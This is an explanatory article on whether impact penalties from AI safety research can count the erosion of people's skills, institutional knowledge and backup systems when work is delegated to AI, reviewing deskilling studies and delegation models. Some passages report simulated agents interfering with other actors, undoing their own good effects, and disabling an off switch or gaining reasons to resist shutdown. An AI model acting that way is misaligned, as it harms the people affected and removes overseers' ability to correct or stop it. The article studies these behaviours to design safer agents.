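# Counting the loss of human fallback capacity as a side effect of AI

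## Background: fallback capacity and impact penalties

Fallback capacity is what people and their organisations could achieve if the artificial intelligence (AI) systems they use stopped working. An accounts department or hospital ward that hands tasks to an AI often gets more done while the system runs, but its staff may lose the ability to do those tasks themselves. This loss is unintended and does not appear in the organisation's results as long as the AI keeps running. AI safety researchers have a tool for unwanted changes of this general sort called an impact penalty, which designers subtract from an AI agent's reward when the agent changes the world in ways its task did not require. They first tested it in small simulated worlds of vases, boxes and conveyor belts. Whether it can also count a forgotten skill is an open question, and the answer depends on how the penalty works and what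 exactly people stand to lose.

### Skills, institutional knowledge and independent infrastructure

Delegation means giving an AI a task that people would otherwise have done themselves. Withdrawal means that a stated set of AI systems stops acting at a stated time for a stated period. The cause might be an outage, a lapsed contract or a decision to shut down a dangerous system. Fallback capacity depends on how long the withdrawal lasts and how many systems it covers. For example, an office that copes without its AI for a day may not cope for three months.

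Fallback capacity has three components. Skills are what individual people can do. Institutional knowledge is what an organisation knows about its own workings, much of it unwritten, such as why an odd rule exists, which exceptions matter and whom to call. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) attributes resilience under stress to people who understand why systems behave as they do and how past decisions shaped them. It warns that firms that reduce the number of such people may keep up their output while losing the capacity to recover. Independent infrastructure is the equipment, records and software that work without the AI.

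*The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), which treats AI failure as a matter of operational resilience in firms, describes a fallback as a way for a service to continue, in degraded or manual form, after the AI component is lost. A fallback counts only if it has staff who can still work without the AI and who practise often enough to stay able. Otherwise it is "fictional", even if a plan exists on paper. *AI Debris* (2026) argues that organisations often expect human capability to return once they remove a system, but may find themselves short of skilled staff, tacit knowledge and confidence in their own judgement. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) notes that economists have begun to model fallback skill as an investment. The description fits, because the skill takes effort to maintain and its benefit comes when the AI fails.

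The payroll office in this example and its numbers are invented. Without AI, the office's clerks have a 0.90 chance of closing a month correctly, meaning that every employee gets the right pay on the right day. The office then brings in an AI that does the calculations and drafts the tax filings, and the chance rises to 0.99. The clerks delegate nearly everything to it for a year. If the AI then goes down and the clerks have to close a month alone, their chance of getting it right is 0.54.

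Assisted performance, how well people do the task with the AI, is 0.99. Unaided performance, how well they do it without the AI, was 0.90 at first and 0.54 later. With the AI, the office would expect about one faulty month in eight years, compared with more than one a year before. A manager who watches only assisted performance would see a success and miss the fall in unaided performance of 0.36, two-fifths of its original level. An office that stayed at 0.54 would get between five and six months a year wrong.

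Any of the three components could account for the drop. The clerks may have forgotten how to handle someone who leaves mid-month, the colleague who knew why the night shift's overtime arrives a week late may have retired, or the office may have let the licence for its old payroll software lapse. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) claims that it is universal for performance to improve with a tool while the capability to work without it declines. That is a strong claim, though *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) offers evidence of such a decline in individuals.

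Such losses worry writers on gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) traces this to AI replacing people in the economy, culture and the state. The more people depend on an AI, the more disruptive it is to switch off. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) makes this point about essential infrastructure and markets, and *The Closing Window* (2026) makes it about governments that may want to restrain AI development.

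### Agents, rewards and the no-op

Impact penalties come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns which actions bring it the most reward. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) set up the problem as a Markov decision process, the field's standard form. At each time step, the world is in some state s, which describes everything the model includes. The agent takes an action a, and a transition function gives the probability of each possible next state. A policy is a rule for what the agent does in every state. The designers write the reward function r(s, a), which assigns a number to each action in each state.

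A discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later reward count for less by multiplying a reward k steps away by γᵏ. The value of a state is the total discounted reward that an agent can expect from that state onwards if it follows the best available policy. In the payroll office, suppose one step is a month, a correct closing earns a reward of 1, and γ is 0.9. If the AI has a 0.99 chance of closing each month correctly, forever, the value is 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.81 × 0.99 + … = 9.9.

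One of the agent's actions, the no-op, has the same effect as switching the agent off for one step. If the AI takes the no-op in March, it does no payroll work that month, but it may act again in April.

Designers need a penalty because a reward function is easy to leave incomplete. Krakovna and colleagues give the case of an agent whose task is to get from one point to another as fast as possible, with a vase on the shortest path. The designers left the vase out of the reward, so the agent walks through it. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, explain that such gaps are hard to close because a complete reward would need one part for the task and another for everything else in the environment that ought to stay as it is. A penalty on large changes is a coarse substitute for that second part. Designers who use it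 assume that people have already arranged the world more or less to suit themselves.

The general form subtracts the penalty from the task reward at every step:

total reward = r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; bₜ₊₁)

Here sₜ is the state at step t, and aₜ is the action the agent takes in that state. The penalty compares the next state, sₜ₊₁, with the baseline state, bₜ₊₁. The deviation measure d calculates how far apart the two states are, and β sets how heavily that difference weighs against the task.

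A rigid ban on irreversible change would be simpler than a penalty, but it would also forbid making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. A penalty can allow an irreversible change when the reward for it is large enough. Suppose, with invented figures, that breaking a vase and breaking the eggs each produce a deviation of 0.5 and that β is 10, so either one reduces the agent's reward by 5. Walking through the vase saves a step worth 1, so the agent goes around it. Making the omelette adds a reward of 50, so the agent breaks the eggs.

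The agent ignores the penalty if β is too small and does nothing if β is too large. Lindner and colleagues point out that the useful range in between can be narrow, so a designer who lowers β in fixed steps until the agent starts to work may go straight from an idle agent to an unsafe one. Krakovna and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiments by trying eight values between 0.1 and 300 and keeping the one that scored best on a measure of safe performance hidden from the agent. Designers have no such score outside a simulation.

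### Three baselines

The simplest baseline is the starting state, so the current world is compared with the world as it was when the agent began. This works as long as only the agent changes anything. Krakovna and colleagues showed what happens otherwise with a small grid simulation of a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant. A dish moves along the belt towards a hungry customer, who eats it when it arrives. The agent's task is to reach a goal square, which takes the same number of steps whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt. Once the customer has eaten, the world can never return to its starting state, and the agent is penalised for that. The agent therefore knocks the dish off the belt before the customer can eat it. This is interference, meaning that the agent prevents changes that other people or natural processes would have brought about. On a scale where 1 is the desired behaviour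 and 0 the undesired one, agents with either of the two deviation measures described below scored 0 under this baseline, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.8.

The inaction baseline removes the fault by comparing the current world with the one that would exist if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer would have eaten the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to interfere, and in the experiments it reached near-optimal scores. A different fault appears when the task is to prevent something. In a second simulation, a vase travels along a belt and will break at the end, and the agent earns a reward for lifting it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase is a deviation from the baseline, and the agent is penalized for it at every step after the rescue. The agent does best by lifting the vase off, collecting the reward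 and putting the vase back on the belt to break. Krakovna and colleagues use the term "offsetting" for this behavior, in which an agent undoes its own effects to return to the baseline.

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposed the stepwise inaction baseline to fix this problem. This baseline is the state that would have followed from the previous state if the agent had taken a no-op instead of its last action, so it includes the effects of everything the agent did earlier. The agent is penalized for each action only once, when it acts. After the rescue, there is no penalty for doing nothing, and the agent leaves the vase where it is. In the experiments of Krakovna and colleagues, every penalty with this baseline passed both the sushi test and the vase test.

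The stepwise inaction baseline handles delayed effects poorly. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it hits the ground, it would have broken even if the agent had done nothing since the drop. The usual remedy is an inaction rollout. The designer simulates a run of no-ops from the actual state and another from the baseline state, then compares the two futures. The vase breaks only in the run from the actual state, so the penalty applies to the action that dropped it.

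That remedy solves only part of the problem, as Vika (2020) showed with two cases in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*. In the first, an agent has to open the front door to go shopping. Once the door is open, an open door is the default, so the agent has no incentive to close it. In the second, a car accelerates along a road with a red light and a pedestrian ahead. With the rollout, the agent incurs the penalty for the collision when it accelerates, whether or not it later brakes. Once the car is moving, a no-op would lead to hitting the pedestrian, so running the light incurs no further penalty. Braking probably would, since it departs from the default.

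Closing the door and braking are both forms of offsetting, and both are desirable. Lindner and colleagues argue that an agent should be free to undo effects that were only a means to completing its task, such as the open door, but should not undo what the task was meant to achieve, such as the unbroken vase. None of the three baselines separates these cases. Vika suggests returning to the inaction baseline, which permits all offsetting, and writing the task reward so that the agent keeps receiving it for as long as the task stays done. An agent that broke the rescued vase would then lose reward. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to deter offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent overlook harm in the rewarded states, that many tasks have no clear moment of completion, and that an agent that keeps receiving reward after finishing its work has a new reason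 to resist being switched off. They regard offsetting as an unsolved problem.

All the baselines that rely on a no-op also rest on the assumption that doing nothing is safe. This is usually true for a cleaning robot, but an agent driving a car on a winding road would crash if it did nothing at almost any moment. Krakovna and colleagues observe that such an agent would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the coffee would also spill in the crash. One could choose a better default, such as following the road, but somebody would have to define it for each task.

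### Two deviation measures

After choosing a baseline, the designer still has to decide how to measure the difference between two states. An obvious first attempt is to check whether the agent could return to the baseline state. But this measure reaches its maximum as soon as the agent can't return, so the penalty for breaking a hundred vases is no larger than for breaking one.

Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues introduced, looks at every state the agent might want to reach. It first needs a number for how easily the agent can get from a state x to a state y:

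Reach(x; y) = the highest expected value of γᵣᴺ that any policy can achieve

N is the number of steps that the journey from x to y takes under the policy, and γᵣ is a discount factor for reachability, greater than 0 and at most 1. With γᵣ at 0.99, a state that is certainly ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90, and a state that the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. With γᵣ at exactly 1, delay stops mattering, and the number is simply the best chance of ever arriving. The deviation measure is then

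d_RR(s; b) = (1/|S|) · Σ max(Reach(b; x) − Reach(s; x), 0)

where s is the actual state, b the baseline state, S the set of all states, |S| the number of states in it, and the sum Σ runs over every state x in S. For each x the formula takes the reachability from the baseline state and subtracts the reachability from the actual state. If x has become harder to reach, the difference is positive and counts. If x has become easier to reach, the difference is negative, and the maximum with 0 removes it. Relative reachability is thus the average fall in how easily each state can still be reached.

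Suppose there are two vases, each either whole or broken, a broken vase can't be mended, and nothing else matters. This gives four states. Ignoring delay, an agent that starts with both vases whole can reach all four. If it breaks one vase, two states become unreachable and the measure is 2/4, or 0.5. If it breaks both, three become unreachable and the measure is 0.75, so the greater damage now gets a larger penalty.

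Turner and colleagues replaced states with goals. Attainable utility is the most reward an agent could still collect, from the present state, under a given reward function, and their method, attainable utility preservation, penalises changes in it across a whole set of auxiliary reward functions. These are extra goals that the agent does not pursue and that serve only as measuring sticks. The original penalty is

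Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, no-op)|

The sum runs over the auxiliary reward functions, indexed by i. Qᵢ(s, a) is the discounted reward the agent can expect under the i-th function if it takes action a in state s and then acts optimally for that function. The vertical bars denote absolute value. Turner and colleagues divide this penalty by the sum of all the Qᵢ(s, no-op) to cancel the units of the auxiliary rewards, then multiply the result by a weight λ, which plays the same role as β.

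Krakovna and colleagues restate the same idea as a comparison between two states, which allows it to go with any baseline:

d_AU(s; b) = (1/n) · Σ |Vᵢ(b) − Vᵢ(s)|

Here n is the number of auxiliary reward functions, and Vᵢ(s) and Vᵢ(b) are the attainable utilities under the i-th function from the actual state and the baseline state. Relative reachability is close to a special case of this formula. If each state has its own auxiliary reward function, which gives a reward of 1 for reaching that state and 0 otherwise, and the agent can collect each reward only once, then the values become reachabilities.

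The remaining difference is that relative reachability counts only decreases, while attainable utility counts changes in either direction. If a goal is worth 0.90 from the baseline state and 0.99 from the actual state, a measure of decreases gives 0 and a measure of absolute change gives 0.09. If the goal is worth 0.54 from the actual state, both give 0.36. Krakovna and colleagues point out that designers can use either convention with either measure.

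Turner and colleagues penalize an agent for gaining abilities as well as losing them, with the off switch in mind. If an agent expects its operators to shut it down when it does nothing, disabling the switch raises its attainable utility under almost every reward function, because it can achieve no goal once it is off. A penalty on decreases alone does not discourage this, but a penalty on absolute change does. In their simulated test of this situation, relative reachability and a decrease-only variant of their own method both failed, while the full method let the shutdown happen. Krakovna and colleagues found the same difference between the two kinds of penalty in an off-switch test with the inaction baseline. They also note that penalizing all change gets in the way of improvements. Lindner and colleagues add that neither kind of penalty distinguishes good changes from bad ones of the same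 size. For example, a chemical plant penalized for the mass of its waste may use the reaction that produces the least waste, even if most of that waste is toxic.

These formulas measure the agent's own ability. *Towards a New Impact Measure*, an early statement of the idea, uses that ability as a proxy for what humanity can attain.

Exact relative reachability requires a value for every pair of states, which Krakovna and colleagues say is infeasible for anything much larger than their simulated grids. Attainable utility needs only one set of Q-values for each auxiliary reward function. Turner and colleagues used thirty randomly drawn functions by default, and found that as few as five could produce cautious behaviour in their small worlds. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) keeps the same principle but replaces the Q-values with scoring functions of any kind, and adjusts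 the weight of the penalty during operation to keep the rate of violations within a guaranteed bound.

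## What people can do after AI is taken away

A clerk who closes the monthly books correctly less often once the AI is gone may have lost the skill, may never have learned it, or may still have it but give up sooner when the work gets hard. The cause matters for counting fallback capacity because a lost skill may come back with practice, while one never learned has to be taught. Researchers have found some evidence of each cause, but its quality varies widely.

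The measured loss also depends on whom researchers compare people with. Comparing people with their own earlier scores can show that a skill has declined, but not that they failed to gain a skill they would have learned without AI. To detect that, researchers need a group that did the same work without AI, preferably one chosen at random.

### Giving up sooner

Grace Liu, Brian Christian and colleagues ran three randomised trials for *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. In the first, they paid 354 American adults to work through fifteen fraction problems online. They randomly assigned 191 of them to have an AI assistant, GPT-5, for the first twelve problems. The assistant already had each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the result. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone got the same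 three final problems to work on alone. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their score.

Participants who had been given the assistant solved 57% of the final problems and skipped 20%, while the comparison group solved 74% and skipped 11%. Part of this gap is probably an artefact of the study's exclusions. Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems. People who were weak at fractions could pass that filter by copying from the assistant if they had it. The exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it, which probably left the comparison group stronger.

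The second trial fixed this problem with 667 new participants. Everyone began with three easy problems and no help, and the researchers excluded people based on those results and an attention check. They lost about 12% of one group and 13% of the other. The comparison group also had a sidebar, which showed solutions to the opening problems and disappeared when the assistant did. The gap in solved problems shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. If the AI had no effect, a gap that large would arise by chance in about 2 of 100 such trials. The difference in how often people skipped problems was small enough to be due to chance.

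The third trial replaced fractions with reading questions from practice material for the SAT, an American university entrance test. The 201 participants answered five questions with or without AI and then three alone. Answers given within five seconds counted as skips, since nobody could have read the passage in that time.

| Trial | Group | Solved | Skipped | Wrong (the remainder) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
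| Fractions, first trial | AI, then none | 57% | 20% | 23% |
| | No AI | 74% | 11% | 15% |
| Fractions, second trial | AI, then none | 71% | 10% | 19% |
| | No AI | 77% | 7% | 16% |
| Reading | AI, then none | 76% | 8% | 16% |
| | No AI | 89% | 1% | 10% |

In each trial, extra skipping makes up about half of the gap, and extra wrong answers make up the rest. This split doesn't show how much of the gap skipping caused, because someone who skips a problem might have got it wrong anyway. Still, it suggests that a good part of the loss was in patience. That part may be smaller at work than in an online study with nothing at stake, since a payroll clerk, for example, can't simply skip a problem when colleagues are waiting for their wages.

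How people used the assistant seems to have mattered. Among those with access to it in the second trial, the 61% who said they had mainly asked for answers went on to solve 65% of the final problems. The 27% who said they had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, and the 12% who said they had not used it solved 89%. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so these differences may partly reflect what sort of people they were, although the groups had done about equally well on the opening problems.

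The wrong answers may reflect missed learning more than lost skill, since people are unlikely to forget how to subtract fractions in fifteen minutes. The comparison group had just practised on eleven or twelve problems and seen the correct solution after every mistake, while people who copied answers had practised very little.

### Skills that people never acquired

Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, tested the same people before, during and after access to help on puzzles in which five clues determine the order of six objects. After exclusions, 124 participants worked alone for about eight minutes, then spent twenty minutes in one of three groups, then worked alone again. One group had no assistant in the middle phase. The other two could press a button to reveal the correct position of one object, losing 0.10 points per reveal in one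 group and 0.18 in the other. A solved puzzle earned one point. The AI was simulated and always right. The main score was the number of objects placed correctly per minute.

Most people improved between the first and last phases. The average score rose by 1.95 in the group without help, 1.66 in the group with expensive help and 1.32 in the group with cheap help. All three groups were about equally accurate at the end, but the group with cheap help took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for the group without help. The evidence is weak because the gap between 1.32 and 1.95 was statistically significant only by a lenient standard, a one-sided test at the 10% level.

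If the gap is real, whether people ended up better or worse off depends on the baseline. People with cheap help finished 1.32 above their own starting score but 0.63 below where they would probably have been without the assistant. An impact penalty would therefore count an improvement under a starting-state baseline and a loss under an inaction baseline.

Wu and colleagues also recorded how long people worked on each puzzle before asking for help. Each extra minute of independent work, out of the twenty, was associated with 1.5% higher accuracy and 2.5% faster answers in the last phase. The number of requests did not predict performance once the researchers controlled for initial ability. These are correlations, because participants chose when to ask for help.

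Professionals can also learn less when they use AI. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a trial by Shen and Tamkin at the AI company Anthropic, in which 52 software engineers carried out a basic coding task. All of them could search the web and read instructions, and the researchers prompted half of them to use an AI assistant as well. In a quiz on what they had learned, the engineers with AI averaged 50% and the others 67%. The AI group did especially badly on questions about finding errors in code, a skill they would need if the assistant failed or made a mistake. The trial was small and tested how well people learned new material, so it does not show that experienced programmers forget what they know.

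Studies in education have found similar effects. Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 trial by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students who used GPT-4 for mathematics practice later did worse without it. They also cite Barcaui (2025), who found a lasting drop in performance among undergraduates after AI-assisted coursework.

People who never learn a skill have no earlier score to compare against, so their loss doesn't show up as a drop in scores. An employer who tests only the staff who learned the job before the AI arrived would miss this loss, and might discover it only when those staff retire.

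### The colonoscopy dispute

The most discussed evidence that AI can erode an established skill comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera on a flexible tube, looking for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one.

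At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks suspicious growths on the screen during colonoscopies. The centres were taking part in a trial, so the system ran on some days and not on others. Budzyń and colleagues compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the system was introduced with 648 from days without AI in the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had nearly 28 years of experience on average.

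*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) lists the main criticisms of the study: it included only nineteen doctors, the patients before and after were different, and it did not report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds that comparing two three-month periods cannot rule out seasonal effects or an existing trend. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against blaming AI alone in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*.

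Differences in the patients' age and sex do not fully explain the drop in adenoma detection. The later patients were slightly younger, with a median age of 59 against 62, and more of them were men, 45% against 38%. Doctors in this study found adenomas more often in older patients and in men, so the change in age would lower the detection rate and the change in sex would raise it. When Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for both, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower after the AI was introduced. The patients may also have differed in ways that nobody recorded. For 37% of them, the researchers did not know why a doctor had ordered the examination.

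Margondai and colleagues also find it hard to reconcile a real loss of skill with the study's other outcomes, which did not clearly fall. This objection is weaker for the average number of adenomas found per examination, which dropped from 0.54 to 0.43. That fall of about a fifth matches the proportional fall in the detection rate, although the number varies so much between patients that chance could explain the drop. The objection is stronger for advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, which stayed at about 0.06 per examination. If the doctors did get worse, they seem to have missed mostly the less dangerous growths.

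A Norwegian trial found no such decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before AI was introduced, while they used it and after it was removed. They measured the percentage of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) measuring 5 millimetres or more. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. For the six experienced doctors, the rates in the three phases were 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%. Neither group's rate differed significantly between the first phase and the last.

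For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp in the last phase were 0.93 times those in the first (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). That range is consistent with a modest decline, but not with one as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69. The result for the less experienced doctors is harder to interpret. Three of them performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, and the group gained more than a year of ordinary experience during the study, which could have hidden a loss.

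Pedersen and colleagues think that timing may explain the disagreement. The Polish doctors worked without AI on one day and with it on another, so they kept the habit of relying on it. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using it, and may have regained any lost skill as they practised without it. A simpler possibility is that the experienced Norwegian doctors never relied on the AI much, since it did not raise their detection rate even while they used it.

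The Polish figure is closer to the effect of a one-day outage in a hospital that uses AI routinely, and the Norwegian figure to that of a withdrawal lasting months. Both would fit a loss that appears quickly and fades with practice, but the two studies cannot establish that pattern because they also used different AI systems and different measures of success.

A four-week experiment offers weak evidence that using AI can also leave people worse at spotting fake news on their own. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) held sessions in weeks 0, 2 and 4. In each session, participants judged alone whether news headlines with images were real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot, and then judged new ones alone. Of 105 recruits, 67 completed the study and passed the attention checks. Their accuracy on the new items just after the chatbot discussion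 was 15.3 percentage points lower in week 4 than in week 0. Their accuracy at the start of each session fell by 6.8 points over the same period, which could be chance. Rani and colleagues take this to mean that people partly recovered between sessions, and that dependence or tiredness caused some of the drop straight after using the AI. All the participants used the chatbot, so the study can't show whether accuracy would have fallen without it.

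A separate observational study by Okumura and colleagues bears on how to interpret the Polish colonoscopy result. Doctors in that study maintained their detection rate without AI. *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) defends the study and suggests that the best of the doctors may even have learned from the AI. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the study lasted three years, long enough for ordinary learning to conceal a loss of skill.

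Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, accept the fall but describe it as "skill reallocation". Doctors who can rely on the AI to spot growths may focus instead on exposing more of the bowel wall or judging which growths matter. They consider this change harmless as long as the hospital preserves the skills it would need if the AI were absent or wrong. This condition requires the hospital to maintain fallback capacity, so they mainly dispute how alarming the loss is. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori call their study hypothesis-generating and ask for rigorous trials to test whether the effect is real.

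### Decline over years

Aviation has a longer record. Margondai and colleagues cite Casner and colleagues (2014) for the finding that automation leaves pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakens their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose a failure and decide what to do next. If that is right, a pilot whose automation fails may still be able to fly by hand but struggle to work out what has gone wrong, so testing only hand-flying would overstate the pilot's fallback capacity.

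Pilots' manual skills may decline too. In their reply to van de Sande and colleagues, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori cite a 2016 study by Haslbeck and Hoermann as evidence that heavy automation has reduced them. Both studies concern conventional automation, and it is uncertain how far their results apply to AI.

Evidence from other older technologies is mixed. Lenharo describes a 2018 study by Rinta-Kahila and colleagues in which accountants lost a non-AI automated system they had used for more than a decade and found they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. Margondai and colleagues report that habitual users of satellite navigation had worse spatial memory, which also declined more steeply over three years. But they also cite two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which calculators improved students' mathematical skills. In an analysis they cite of 57 studies, covering more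 than 400,000 older adults, people who used technology had a lower risk of cognitive impairment.

The analysis of older adults provides little evidence about fallback capacity because it measured general mental decline, not the ability to do a particular task that a machine had taken over. The calculator studies are more relevant, and they show that handing over part of a task need not weaken people's skill at the rest. Margondai and colleagues suggest that generative AI may be different because it can also do the thinking that a calculator leaves to its user, but they present this as a hypothesis with little support so far.

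### Assisted scores and unaided ability

The puzzle experiment gives a rough estimate of how much assisted performance can overstate what people can do alone. Wu and colleagues used scores from the middle phase, when help was available, to predict scores in the last phase. The predictions were too high by 0.22 objects per minute for people who had asked for help, about 6% of their actual score, and too low by 0.15 for people who had not. These figures apply only to this puzzle and this assistant, but the experiment shows that the same score can reflect different abilities depending on how much of the work the assistant did.

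A fall in unaided performance can also make an AI look more useful. In the fake-news study, the chatbot raised accuracy by 22 percentage points in week 0 and by 26 in week 4. Participants using the chatbot were no more accurate in week 4, so the benefit appeared to grow because their unaided accuracy had fallen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori raise the same problem for trials of AI in colonoscopy. If doctors in the group without AI use it on other days and get worse at working alone, the trial will exaggerate the AI's benefit.

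Suppose doctors using AI find an adenoma in 30% of examinations (an invented figure). The AI then adds 1.6 percentage points to the Polish doctors' original unaided rate of 28.4%, but 7.6 points to their later unaided rate of 22.4%. A hospital that measured only the current difference would credit the AI with all 7.6 points, even though 6 of them only make up for the decline in its doctors' own detection rate.

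These studies can support estimates for particular people, tasks and conditions, such as the effect of a few minutes with an assistant on the next three fraction problems, but not a general rate at which people lose skills per month of delegation. In the fraction, reading and puzzle experiments, people used AI for twenty minutes at most, and the researchers tested them almost immediately afterwards. The Norwegian trial tested doctors after a longer time without AI, but it combined each doctor's examinations into a single figure for the whole last phase, so it cannot show whether performance dipped in the first week and then recovered. All these experiments tested people one at a time, so they don't show whether a ward or an office could still coordinate its work, or whether its old software would still run.

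Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals audit performance with and without AI separately and schedule regular practice with the system off. If hospitals also recorded how long each doctor had used the AI, and how long it had been off before each test, they could estimate how fast unaided performance falls while doctors use the AI and how fast it recovers once the AI is off.

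## How delegation and skill loss reinforce each other

As the clerks in the invented payroll office lost their skills, the AI's lead over them grew from 0.09 to 0.45, although the AI had not improved. A manager who divides the work by comparing the clerks with the AI would give the AI more of it at the end of the year than at the start. The clerks would then practise less, get worse and lose still more of the work.

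The experiments on unaided performance can't show whether this loop operates, because most were too short and researchers usually decided when people could use the AI. The case for the loop therefore rests on mathematical models, which show what would happen if people learned, forgot and delegated in certain ways.

### Skill when delegation stays fixed

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, describe a person by two numbers between 0 and 1. Skill, θ, stands for expected unaided performance, with 1 as the best possible. Delegation, p, is the share of tasks the person hands to the AI. Skill changes over time according to

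dθ/dt = θ(1 − θ) · [(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ]

The first term in the square brackets represents learning. It grows with the share of tasks the person still does, 1 − p, and with the room left for improvement, 1 − θ, because Huang and Vishnoi assume that people learn from their errors. The second term represents forgetting, which grows with the share of tasks delegated, p, and with the person's current skill, θ. Δ sets the strength of forgetting relative to learning. The factor θ(1 − θ) keeps skill between 0 and 1 and slows all change near either end. Huang and Vishnoi chose this factor for mathematical reasons and do not claim that people learn exactly this way.

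If delegation never changes, skill settles where learning and forgetting cancel out:

θ = (1 − p)/(1 − p + Δp)

With Δ at 2, a person who delegates 20% of tasks ends up with a skill of 0.67, compared with 0.33 for someone who delegates 50% and 0.11 for someone who delegates 80%. Starting skill does not affect these levels, so a novice and an expert who both delegate half their tasks end up at the same 0.33. Someone who cut back from 80% to 20% would eventually climb to 0.67, so forgetting alone does not keep anyone at a low skill level in this model.

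### When delegation responds to performance

The second equation lets people delegate more when the AI does better than they do:

dp/dt = κp(1 − p) · [(1 − θ)² − (1 − K)²]

K is the AI's skill on the same scale as θ, and κ is how fast people change their habits. The terms (1 − θ)² and (1 − K)² measure how bad the person's work and the AI's work are, respectively. Delegation rises while the person's work is worse than the AI's and falls once it is better.

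The two equations have two stable outcomes. In one, the person has full skill and delegates nothing. In the other, the person delegates everything and skill has fallen to 0, which stands for whatever ability people have without practice. A saddle point lies between them, where nothing changes unless the system is disturbed, but almost any small push leads away. There, the person's skill must equal the AI's, so they have no reason to delegate more or less, and delegation must be just high enough to hold skill at that level. For K = 0.5 and Δ = 2, the saddle point is at a skill of 0.5 and a delegation of 0.33.

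The boundary between the two outcomes is the curve of states from which a person would drift exactly into the saddle point. Anyone who delegates more than the boundary value for their skill ends up dependent, and anyone who delegates less ends up skilled. Huang and Vishnoi prove that the boundary rises with skill, so beginners become dependent at lower levels of delegation than experts do. Solving the equations numerically with κ at 3, their default, puts the boundary at a delegation of about 0.15 for a skill of 0.3, 0.24 for a skill of 0.4 and 0.53 for a skill of 0.7.

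Two hypothetical people start with a skill of 0.4 but on opposite sides of the boundary, because one initially delegates 20% of tasks and the other 30%. The table shows their paths, calculated from the equations with the same constants, and the path of a third person who never uses AI. The time units are arbitrary.

| Time | Starts at 20%: skill | Starts at 20%: delegation | Starts at 30%: skill | Starts at 30%: delegation | No AI: skill |
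|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.76 |
| 6 | 0.61 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| 8 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.97 | 0.86 |

Where the two people end up depends on where they started (path dependence), even though the same equations and the same AI apply to both. The person who starts at 20% overtakes the AI at about time 2 and then delegates less and less, while the person who starts at 30% never overtakes it.

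The second person's skill rises at first, which could mislead anyone who tests it. In *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, Di Santi and Florida (2026) propose a "Human Cognitive Drift Rate", the change in performance between two tests taken with the AI off, divided by the time between them. They associate a rate of zero or more with AI use that preserves human ability, and a negative rate with harmful delegation. Between times 0 and 2, the person who starts at 30% has a positive rate of about 0.015, yet is already on the way to losing nearly all their skill. A tester would also have to track the rise in delegation.

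### Better AI and early gains

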